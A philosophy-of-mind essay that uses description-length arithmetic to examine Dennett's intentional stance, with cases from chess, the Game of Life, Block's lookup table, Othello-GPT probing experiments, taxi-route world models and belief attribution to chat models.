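A chess program easily meets Bennett's condition. Its positions and moves differ endlessly, and what unites them is that the moves tend towards checkmate. Dennett remarked in a footnote to *Real Patterns* that the intentional stance can usually eliminate "only ninety percent" of the legal moves. If N moves are legal and the surviving tenth are equally likely, stating the move takes log₂ N bits without the stance and log₂(N/10) with it. The saving is

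log₂ N − log₂(N/10) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits,

however many moves are legal. It is larger than the 2.4 bits saved by narrowing 32 moves to six, because six is nearly a fifth of 32. The figure also assumes that the program never plays a move outside the favoured tenth. If it does so once in every ten moves, the average saving falls to about 2.5 bits.

Suppose the goal of chess and a method of ranking moves take 8,000 bits to state. At a saving of 3.3 bits a move, the intentional stance gives a shorter total description after about 2,400 moves, or 60 games in which the program makes 40 moves each.

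But the program's own code is a rival description of its moves. Suppose the code is a million bits long and has no random element, so it predicts every move exactly. With 32 legal moves, the intentional stance leaves about 1.7 bits per move unexplained. After about 590,000 moves, or nearly 15,000 games, the code becomes the shorter description of the record. For an observer who already has the code, it is shorter from the start, because its million bits don't count toward the length of the description.

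### Chess in the Game of Life

Dennett used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, to describe an observer who already has all the information. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

Some groups of cells travel across the grid, changing shape as they move and regaining their original shape every few ticks. In principle, one can combine these groups with other parts to build a universal computer, which can run any program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

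Dennett supposed that a machine of this kind plays chess against itself. Someone who saw only the dots would probably never guess this, but someone who did could predict the dots by treating them as a computer running a program or, more efficiently still, as a chess player trying to achieve checkmate. With a scheme for translating patterns of dots into moves, the observer could predict that rook will take queen, and so roughly which stream of moving shapes will appear next. The prediction could fail if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine. Dennett nevertheless called the scale of compression "stupendous", contrasting working out White's best move in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations.

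That contrast is between two amounts of work. It tells us nothing about how many bits anyone saves. The starting grid and the rule already fix the whole future of this world, as Dennett himself stressed when he introduced it. The rule takes 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's two states and the nine possible numbers of neighbours that are on. The starting grid takes at most 10¹³ bits. After that, every later frame is free, and so is every chess move. If H(M | S, R) is the uncertainty in bits about the next move M, given the starting grid S and the rule R, then

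H(M | S, R) = 0,

and no stance can reduce it. An observer who sees the chess position but lacks the full grid really is uncertain, by log₂ N bits if nothing favours one legal move over another, and the stance removes 3.3 of them.

The intentional stance therefore saves a lot of computation for someone who has the grid and the rule. Updating 10¹³ cells through 300,000 generations takes 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about 95 years at a billion steps a second. But Dennett defined a real pattern by the length of its description, not by the time it takes to use that description.

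Both savings can be put on a single scale by counting each doubling of computing time as one bit. Simulating one move then counts as about 61 bits, and an intentional prediction that takes a billion steps counts as about 30. This 31-bit advantage doesn't grow with the number of moves, because both computing times increase in proportion. But the intentional stance leaves 1.7 bits unexplained on every move, so after 19 moves the simulation has the lower total. The simulation would still take 95 years per move, so it seems better to report the two savings separately.

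Saving computation can be just as important as saving bits. McCarthy had already imagined robots that live inside the Game of Life, know its rule and have a record of the starting grid, so they lack no information about their world. But a robot's simulation runs more slowly than the world it simulates, so it never catches up with the present. No shortcut can work for every configuration either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots, but admitted he had no idea how to prove this. His argument rules out a universal method of prediction, but it doesn't show that beliefs are the only good shortcut.

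### A network with its weights on file

A trained network's parameters, or weights, are like the starting grid in the Game of Life. Together with the input, they determine the output, apart from random choices that engineers can record. The intentional stance saves no bits for an engineer who has the weights and the question. It usually saves little computation either, because the engineer can run the network and read the answer a few seconds later. It saved much more with the Game of Life machine, where the physical stance was hopelessly slow.

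So saying that the model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia is useful when the engineer doesn't know what people will ask, or wants to say something about all the questions they might ask. It is pointless for predicting one answer to one known question. McCarthy wrote that even when a program's complete listing is available, ascribing beliefs to it may yield general statements about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations could. Running the network on a thousand questions about Australia gives a thousand answers. The claim that it will treat Canberra as the capital whenever the matter comes up also covers travel plans and crossword clues that nobody has written yet, so the claim is more likely to be wrong.

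The number of bits saved also depends on whether one counts the weights as given. A network with seven billion 16-bit weights takes 112 billion bits, while a bit map of a million answers at 100 bits each takes 100 million. The weights are therefore more than a thousand times as long as the bit map, whereas a list of beliefs might be far shorter than it. Dennett's criterion compares a description with the bit map, regardless of whether the observer already has the weights. That seems right, since otherwise downloading a model would mean that it no longer had beliefs for the person who downloaded it. But an engineer who finds a compact set of beliefs by this criterion has found a pattern in the answers, and it is still unknown whether anything in the weights corresponds to it.

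### Formal tests of agency

Several researchers have turned the choice between stances into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two kinds of hypothesis about a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device hypothesis is a direct rule for how outputs depend on the history of inputs and outputs. With an agent hypothesis, we assume the system has a goal and predict that it will take the actions that best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes.

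The calculation has three steps. It first averages the probability that all the device hypotheses give to the observed outputs, weighting each by its prior probability, to obtain M_d. It then does the same for the agent hypotheses to obtain M_g. Finally, it starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This is another way to compare description lengths. If the agent hypotheses encode the behaviour in ten fewer bits than the device hypotheses, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of an agent. Orseau and colleagues considered the thermostat a borderline case because its descriptions as an agent and as a device are about equally simple. They considered the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, a clear case for the agent description. The network merely reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is a much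 simpler description than a large list of apparently arbitrary weights.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world chooses its next step from its last step and the kind of cell in front of it. The four directions and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ possible deterministic devices. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. They could steer the triangle along any path and compare the two scores. They found that some paths fit a device better and others fit an agent better, and that the triangle could change its goal and still count as an agent if it did so rarely.

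Their formulas can also mistake a simple mechanism for an agent. Suppose that the triangle, already facing the right way, slides 20 cells in a straight line onto the red balloon. The agent hypotheses encode this path in about 6.4 bits and the device hypotheses in about 12.6, so the odds are more than 70 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. A ball that rolled along a groove into the balloon would get the same score. The device hypotheses need more bits because they give no extra probability to continuing straight. The result therefore depends on which simple mechanisms the experimenter included, and a test with too few of them will classify too many things as agents.

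Orseau and colleagues also considered including every computable device and weighting each by the length of its program. One of these devices is a planner supplied with a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner. Penalising slow programs would give agents a larger advantage, because a device that plans is slow. But the calculation doesn't penalise agents for the computation their own planning takes, so it would then favour them too easily. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggested counting the length of a goal twice. This adjustment to the prior probabilities involves the same trade-off between bits and computation as in the Game of Life.

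*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether a machine can be interpreted as solving a particular kind of problem, rather than comparing predictions. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, someone must act without seeing the full state of the world. The ideal solver keeps a probability for each possible state, updates the probabilities after each observation, and chooses the best action based on them. The test assigns such a set of probabilities to every internal state of the machine, then checks whether the machine's state changes match correct updating and whether its actions are the best ones for the goal.

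This is much closer to a test of belief, and it suits someone who can inspect the whole system, but a thermostat can pass it. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at each step, independently of earlier steps, and the sensor is right 90% of the time. A thermostat that enters one state after a cold reading and another after a warm one then has exactly the right states for "90% likely to be cold" and "90% likely to be warm", and it heats when it should. If we instead suppose the sensor is right 80% of the time, the same thermostat still passes, but its states now count as beliefs that the room is 80% likely to be cold or warm.

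*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system, including a lectern, has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of states that combine something like belief with something like desire. This is to be expected, since any behaviour is optimal in a world where success doesn't depend on behaviour. The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), develops the mathematics for systems described purely by their outward behaviour. Both papers consist of definitions and proofs, with no experiments on trained models.

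MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, scored a system by how much a goal helps to predict its actions. Their method takes a goal, finds the noisy pursuer of that goal that best fits the observed choices, and compares its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision among n options, the score is the average of

log₂ π(a) − log₂(1/n),

where π(a) is the probability that the noisy pursuer gives to the action actually chosen. They computed the score for simulated agents in a small grid world with a cliff, and it fell as the agents' choices became more random. For a chess player who always chooses evenly from the best tenth of the moves, it would be the familiar 3.3 bits. But a thermostat with two options gets one bit, the most that anything with two options can get, because the comparison is with random guessing and takes no account of the simple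 rule that predicts the switch just as well.

All these methods except the POMDP test reveal more about a system's goals than about its knowledge. In the grid experiments, Orseau and colleagues computed the agent's best moves from the actual map, which assumes that every agent knew where the balloons were. MacDermott and colleagues likewise took the structure of the world as given. McGregor, timorl and Virgo's framework attributes beliefs and desires together. McCarthy suspected that one can sometimes attribute beliefs without attributing goals, but most of the formal work has concentrated on goals.

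One could adapt the Bayesian comparison to knowledge by holding the goal fixed and varying the map. The experimenter could put the red balloon behind a wall and compare the hypothesis that the triangle knows where it is with the hypothesis that the triangle has to search. If the triangle goes straight to the balloon wherever the experimenter hides it, the evidence soon favors the first hypothesis by many bits. If a search would begin behind that wall anyway, both hypotheses predict the same path, and watching for longer won't distinguish them.

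## A lookup table, an Othello network and a taxi-route network

When two hypotheses about what a system knows predict the same behaviour, an observer may hope to decide between them by looking inside the system. Dennett's definition of belief gives no obvious reason to look, since it requires only that the behaviour fit the pattern. Some philosophers object by describing systems whose behaviour fits perfectly but whose workings are so crude that it seems absurd to say they believe or know anything.

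### Block's table of replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in that time, and keep the strings in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence of that string. After the judge's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it replies sensibly to anything.

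Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly. He accepted that beings who work very differently from people, such as Martians with another psychology, could be intelligent. He compared his machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he added that the machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had arisen by cosmic accident, without any clever programmers. He denied that it was intelligent because its processing is so elementary.

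Dennett's test for a real pattern doesn't rule out the lookup table. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. A version that stores a single reply to each remark needs fewer entries, because the judge types only fifty of the sentences. That leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ possible sequences of remarks, each ending in a reply that takes about 50 bits. This table is the bit map of everything the machine could say. A description of Aunt Bertha might take 10¹⁸ bits, and would still be so much shorter than the table that no choice of language could reverse the comparison. The pattern in the machine's possible replies is therefore as real as the pattern in hers.

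It is harder to explain why the machine doesn't know that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its answer is right, and not by luck, because the programmers chose it for being true. But the fact is stored separately in an enormous number of entries. If someone changed one of them to "Sydney", the machine would give the new answer in one conversation and the old answer in all the others. No single change inside the machine would count as a change of belief. This may be a better reason to deny that it knows the capital than the simplicity of its search.

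Christopher Peacocke extended the objection to everything a person does. In *Sense and Content* (1983) he imagined a human body with no brain, whose limbs move in response to radio signals from a computer on Mars. The computer holds a vast but finite list of conditionals, each specifying what a typical person would do after a particular history of stimulation. The body walks, talks and keeps appointments. Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires, although anyone can predict its behavior by attributing them to it.

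A defender of Dennett could reply that the believer is the body together with the computer. The distance to Mars is irrelevant, and Dennett wrote a story about a man whose brain controls his body by radio from a vat. But the larger system still relies on a list with a separate entry for every situation, so we have the same reason to doubt that it knows anything.

### Why nobody could build the table

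Block's machine could not be built, because the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ particles, far too few to store 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Block answered this objection by saying that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good answer when the claim is a definition, and Dennett's statement that to be a believer just is to be predictable by the intentional strategy looks very much like a definition.

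The impossibility matters more when we ask what someone may conclude about an actual machine. Any machine that fits in a room and can hold an hour's conversation on any subject has far fewer parts than possible replies, so it must use the same parts to construct many of them, and to do that it must exploit some structure in the conversations. Dennett made a related proposal in 1978, in response to an earlier version of Block's paper. As Block reports it, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources it requires.

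Block replied that this gives up the behaviourist position, because it sets a condition on what goes on inside. He was right, though the concession is small, since we can often tell that a machine is too compact to be a table by measuring how much it can store, without knowing how it works. Block also argued that if intelligence requires avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since they may only have methods that postpone it for long enough. But if postponing it is enough, some variant of his machine might qualify too. For such a variant, he suggested restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or combining a modest number of stored conversations with a set of verbal tricks.

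The second suggestion shows that compactness implies little, since a bag of tricks also reuses the same parts to produce many replies. A compact machine with the right behaviour must exploit some structure, but not necessarily the structure an observer has in mind when attributing beliefs to it.

Block's other counterexample is less convincing. He imagined a computer that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in their body. He thought this computer was arguably unintelligent, but admitted that his argument was incomplete. Unlike the table, the computer contains a counterpart for every part of the person's brain. If someone altered the simulated brain to remember a different capital, the computer's answers would change wherever the person's would if their memory were altered in the same way.

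*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that were right, the behavioural test would survive, but one would have to find a relevant difference between the machine's replies and an intelligent speaker's. The machine's ignorance of today's news is not enough, because Block had already pointed out that an intelligent castaway might have heard no news for twenty-five years.

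### The early queen

Dennett gives a counterexample to Fodor's view that beliefs are sentences in an inner language, which seems to offer a firmer requirement than compactness. It appears in his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). A designer of chess programs had complained about a rival program, saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. But the program contained nothing even roughly equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early", and the habit was a by-product of rules about other things.

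In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor answered by distinguishing the rules a system follows from the things it thinks about. A system can follow a rule built into its workings without representing the rule anywhere. But Fodor held that a thought about the queen's position can cause a move only if the system explicitly represents that position. On his view, the designer's remark describes a tendency of the program, not a belief it literally has.

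This division seems fair. Dennett's example shows that a general policy can be real and predictive even though no part of the system states it. It doesn't show the same about particular facts, such as where the queen is or whether a diamond is still in a vault, and when people ask whether a model knows something, they usually mean a fact of this kind. But inner sentences are plainly not enough for knowledge. Block's table is full of them, including many that state that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Fodor also required the sentences to play the right part in producing behaviour, and each sentence in the table has an effect only if one particular conversation occurs.

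### A network that learned Othello

Experimenters can look for such a representation in a trained network and then change it. An early and influential attempt used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone given only a list of earlier moves generally has to work out the discs' current colours to tell which moves are legal.

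In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. The model received only the names of the squares in order of play, with no description of the board, from about 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to continue a game with a legal move. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal about once in 10,000 cases.

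It can't have managed this by looking up old games. There are about 24.6 million ways to play just the first ten moves, more than the number of games in the training data, and a full game usually runs to about sixty moves. Li and colleagues also trained a version after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This version still hardly ever chose an illegal move in games with that opening.

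They then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, or about 13 on a board. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, got 1.7% wrong, or about one square. A flexible probe may work out much of the board itself instead of reading it from the activations, so they also tried it on an untrained network with random weights. It got about 26% wrong there, so the difference must come from something the trained model learned.

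The decisive experiment tested whether the model used this information. Li and colleagues altered the model's activations partway through the calculation until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, then let the model finish. If the model relied on the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It made 0.12 errors on average, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Without the change to its activations, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. In a second set of trials, which used altered boards that no legal game can reach, the errors averaged 0.06 with the change and 2.59 without it.

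The second set of trials is more telling because it used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. A table that lists a response to every possible game has no entry for them. Yet changing the network's representation of a single disc to the other colour, which nobody could do in Block's table, altered the whole set of predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the linear probes' poor results to their categories, which classified discs by colour. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A disc that is "mine" is black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. A probe for black discs must therefore combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a simple sum can't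 do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were highly accurate by the model's fourth layer, and interventions based on them again changed the predicted legal moves.

This result makes the original finding more secure, because a linear probe is unlikely to construct a board that the network doesn't represent. It also shows that a failed probe can be weak evidence that the board is absent, since the first linear probes missed it only because the experimenters had described it in terms of the wrong pair of colours.

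Other results suggest that the model works out the board using shortcuts and narrow rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. One layer can hardly replay thirty moves in order and flip the discs after each, so it probably estimates their colours by some shortcut. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a blog post, Adam Karvonen and others examined a larger version and found many separate rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. One rule was, roughly, that B4 is empty if it doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves.

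The model still represents the board. It uses the heuristics to work out the position, and the interventions show that it then uses the result. In Fodor's terms, the model represents the discs explicitly, but nobody has found an explicit representation of the rule about trapping them. One could say that it knows which discs are its own but only behaves as if it knew the rules. Even its knowledge of the discs may be patchy, because a shortcut that works in nearly all games will be right only by luck in some unusual ones.

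### A map of New York

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found much less coherence in networks trained on taxi routes. The training data were millions of turn-by-turn routes through New York, each beginning with its starting point and destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise, and a third from random drives. After training, almost every turn the networks chose was legal, and probes could identify the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

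Legal turns are weak evidence of a map. At many crossings in a city laid out as a grid the same turns are legal, so a network that had lost track of its position would often still choose one of them. Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that depends on longer continuations. They relied on a result from the theory of automata, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Let V(s) be the set of all valid ways to continue a sequence s. Two sequences s and t lead to the same state exactly when

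V(s) = V(t).

Two taxi routes lead to the same state if they reach the same intersection and have the same destination, even if they used different streets. This gives two tests of a network. For sequence compression, the experimenters choose two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The network accepts a continuation if it gives each step more than some minimum probability. For sequence distinction, they choose two sequences that lead to different states, find the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other, and check whether the network distinguishes the two sequences by the same continuations.

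The network trained on shortest routes passed the compression test for only about a tenth of the pairs, and it missed most of the true distinctions. The network trained on random drives made almost all the distinctions but passed the compression test only about half the time.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the city implied by the networks' routes, adding a street wherever a route required one. The resulting map was a tangle of impossible streets that ran in the wrong directions and passed over others. The same weakness appeared when they forced the network trained on shortest routes to take a different legal turn 1% of the time. Its success in reaching the destination fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The network trained on random drives did much better, presumably because its training routes often continued from places that a sensible driver would have avoided.

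An observer who compressed a record of ordinary trips might well have concluded that the first network knew the street map. The probes would have supported this conclusion, since they found the current intersection in the activations. The sequence tests and the detours refuted it, and both use only the network's outputs. So looking inside a system doesn't always give better evidence than watching its behaviour, and a probe without an intervention can mislead in the same direction as a narrow record of behaviour. Dennett's test would have given a better result if the data had included detours, because describing the network as having a correct map would then have required a long list of exceptions.

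Vafa and colleagues also applied the sequence tests to Othello. A network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly, although both nearly always chose legal moves. The gap is probably due to the random games being more varied. Strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, so a network can predict their moves without keeping track of the rest.

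In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues examined how networks learn something new. In their inductive bias probe, they briefly train an already trained network on a small additional task whose answers depend only on the true state, then see how it extends what it has learned to other cases, and they repeat this with many such tasks. If the network organises its inputs by state, it should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same state and be able to give different answers to two that don't. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal next moves. A network trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions very accurately, but after further training to predict forces, it produced a law unlike Newton's, and a different law for each sample of solar systems.

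This test is demanding, because someone may know a thing and fail to apply it to an unfamiliar task. Failing the test seems less serious than getting lost after one unexpected turn. The Othello result is also compatible with Li's interventions, because a network could track every disc to calculate the legal moves and then draw mostly on those moves when it learns something else.

### What competence implies

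If the taxi network failed because its competence was narrow, a wide enough competence might guarantee a map. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in *General agents need world models* (2025). They assume the environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, at least two actions are available, and every state can eventually be reached from every other. The agent is given goals, which can be chains of up to n smaller goals, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

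The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose that taking a certain street leads to a traffic jam with probability P. One can give the agent the goal of taking the street a hundred times and either meeting the jam at most 30 times or meeting it more than 30 times, where its first action commits it to one alternative. A competent agent usually picks the alternative that is more likely to come true. By raising the limit from 0 to 100 and noting where the agent switches, one finds roughly the number of jams to expect, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate P̂. Richens and colleagues show that

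|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.3, n is 201 (two for each trial and one for the first action) and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the estimate is off by at most 0.05. The bound tightens as the goals get longer. Richens and colleagues prove that no such recovery is possible in general for agents that pursue only immediate goals, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in a thermostat.

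Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently competent agent's behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment. Dennett would have said something close to this about such an agent. The taxi network doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because it is not competent from every intersection it might reach. The theorem is also weaker evidence about inner structure than the paper's title suggests, because the procedure for recovering probabilities uses only the agent's choices, not how it makes them. A table with a separate entry for every combination of goal and situation would satisfy the assumptions and yield the same probabilities. So the theorem doesn't show whether the agent consults a model. The compactness argument rules out a literal table for an agent of realistic size, but it doesn't rule out heuristics.

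### Patterns in outputs and patterns in networks

Contributors to an exchange about language models in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* disagreed about the same issue. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) treated grammatical structure as a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Typical evidence is that a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2, by then an old model, was correct in all but a few of the cases they show.

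In their commentary, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman asked whether these patterns are in linguistic outputs or in cognition. They also suspected that the comparison with Dennett might be backwards. In the Game of Life, simple, exact rules produce complicated patterns. Formal grammar might likewise be the simple underlying rule rather than a convenient summary of something messier.

In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) preferred to compare grammar with belief. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if the thought has never occurred to them, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to that belief. Futrell and Mahowald concluded that a pattern can be real and can explain behaviour without mapping neatly onto any one mechanism.

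Raphaël Millière thought this too modest. He argued in his commentary that the notion of a real pattern is so broad that many statistical regularities qualify, whereas researchers can sometimes show that a model carries out a particular algorithm. They do this by swapping parts of its internal state between inputs. Suppose one part of the state encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. If an experimenter runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" but replaces that part with its counterpart from "The key to the cabinet", the model should switch from "are" to "is". If such swaps have the predicted effect at many places in the network and in many sentences, that is good evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

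Millière recognised that any network implements any algorithm if the scheme for translating between them is elaborate enough. The same problem arises with a dictionary that translates a stone's temperatures into chess. He proposed to allow only fairly simple translations, and to require the algorithm to predict the results of new interventions and unfamiliar inputs. Futrell and Mahowald agreed that causal interventions are the most promising method, but expected less tidy results. An interpretability method that is too flexible can find structure that isn't there. They also pointed out that a brain, too, would fail a test that required an exact circuit for each linguistic rule.

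The disagreement is partly about how much evidence to expect, and on that Futrell and Mahowald's caution seems justified. A board representation built from a bag of heuristics is the kind of untidy result they predicted. But their account of belief leaves out the new data that Millière's interventions produce, which an attribution of belief may or may not compress. In Li's first set of trials, an observer who ignored the altered disc would have mispredicted roughly 2.7 of the model's moves per trial. At six bits to name a square, correcting those predictions would take about 16 bits. An observer who assumed the model believed the disc had been flipped would have needed less than one bit on average. Describing the model as having a belief about that disc therefore saves about 15 bits per trial, a saving that no record of ordinary games could have revealed.

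Evidence from inside a system can therefore extend Dennett's test instead of replacing it. To meet the extended test for a belief, a system needs some state that an experimenter can change so that everything the belief was supposed to explain changes to match. It doesn't need inner sentences or a tidy algorithm. Othello-GPT has such states for its discs, while Block's table has none. Many human beliefs, such as the one about the moon and cheese, may have none either, and for those an observer has only behaviour as evidence.

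The Othello experimenters also had the advantage of knowing beforehand that there were 64 squares, each with three possible contents, and they could calculate from the rules exactly what should follow from any change. Even so, the first linear probes they trained used the wrong categories. Nobody has a comparable list of what a model trained on ordinary text might represent, or rules that determine everything it should say if one of those things changed.

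## A chat model that answers factual questions

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a network trained first to predict the next word in a vast collection of text and then to hold a conversation. If it answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, people say that it knows the capital. Factual questions have no rulebook like Othello's, so an observer who wants to test that claim has to start from the model's answers.

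### Forty wordings of one question

Suppose an experimenter asks for the capital of Australia in 40 different wordings, each in a new conversation and each with the same four cities to choose from. Without any view about the model, an observer needs two bits to record each answer, or 80 bits in all. An observer who attributes to the model the belief that Canberra is the capital, and assumes that it wants to answer truthfully, spends two bits on naming the city and then pays mainly for the exceptions. If the model names Canberra in a fraction q of the wordings, and its other answers fall evenly on the other three cities, the total is

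2 + 40 × [H(q) + (1 − q) log₂ 3], with H as in the sum for Dennett's dot frames.

If the model says Canberra 95% of the time, the two exceptions take about 5.9 bits each to encode, and the other 38 answers take less than a tenth of a bit each. The total is about 17 bits. If the model says Canberra only 40% of the time, the total is about 79 bits, and the attribution saves almost no bits.

These totals leave out the bits needed to state the rate. Canberra can come up anywhere from 0 to 40 times, so stating the number takes another 5.4 bits. The totals then rise to 22 and 84, and at 40% the attribution makes the description longer than the plain list of answers. The model now has to name Canberra in at least half of the wordings before the attribution shortens the description.

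As with the dot frames at 40% noise, the pattern becomes detectable with more data. Over 400 wordings at the same rate, the attribution saves about 21 bits out of 800, even after counting the bits needed to state the rate. This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but it seems too weak to call a belief and more like a leaning towards one answer.

The experimenter also has to shuffle the cities. If Canberra always came first, "it picks the first option" would predict the answers just as well. Even with shuffling, "it says Canberra" describes these 40 answers as well as "it believes that Canberra is the capital". By Bennett's standard, attributing the belief becomes useful when the same two bits also predict what the model will do in other tasks, such as addressing a letter to the Australian parliament or planning a tour of embassies, so quiz questions alone can't show that it is useful.

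The experimenter has to check separately whether the attributed belief is true, for example by looking in an atlas. If the model had said Sydney 38 times, attributing the belief that Sydney is the capital would have saved just as many bits. A model that named each country's largest city would already get Australia wrong, because it would answer Sydney. The experimenter could add Turkey, Brazil and Canada, whose capitals also aren't their largest cities, to see whether the model gets such cases right in general.

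### Who attributes beliefs to language models

Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define this as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They ask whether a language model is a kind of photocopier, so that even its new sentences get their meaning from the human text behind them. That idea has trouble with cases in which a model seems to refer to something nobody has written about. These cases are easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions of its own. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an interpretationist can attribute beliefs and intentions to the model without claiming that it is conscious or intelligent.

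Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that belief also requires a disposition to act. An interpretationist attributes beliefs and desires together, because a belief shows only in how a system pursues what it wants. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if a person gave the same replies as a model, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed their words were cooperative. He then asks whether we should assume the same about the model.

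Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the objection that a model which only produces text can't do enough to count as acting. They argue that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. But they think the case is complicated because the agent's goals come from the user's instructions, each session starts without memory of the last, and training seems to produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a settled set of aims. They conclude that it is an open question whether such models have beliefs and desires.

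The borrowed goals seem the least serious of these complications. Dennett's chess computer got its goal from its designers too, and an opponent could still predict its moves. If a user tells an agent to book a trip to the Australian parliament, we know its goal and can learn from its choice of flight where it thinks the parliament is. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because if the agent had no steady aim, we could learn little from its choice of flight.

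David Chalmers has tried to avoid the dispute over what counts as a real belief. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named the project of describing AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the subject of a talk at the Simons Foundation, he argues that language models are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not the system really has it. The abstract for another version of the talk, in May 2026, describes the models as "at least quasi-agents".

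Dennett would consider the prefix "quasi-" unnecessary, because he holds that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably interpretable as one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model has real beliefs. He also objects that ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple 1966 chatbot, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about its user. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly objects that too many artificial systems would have mental states under interpretationism.

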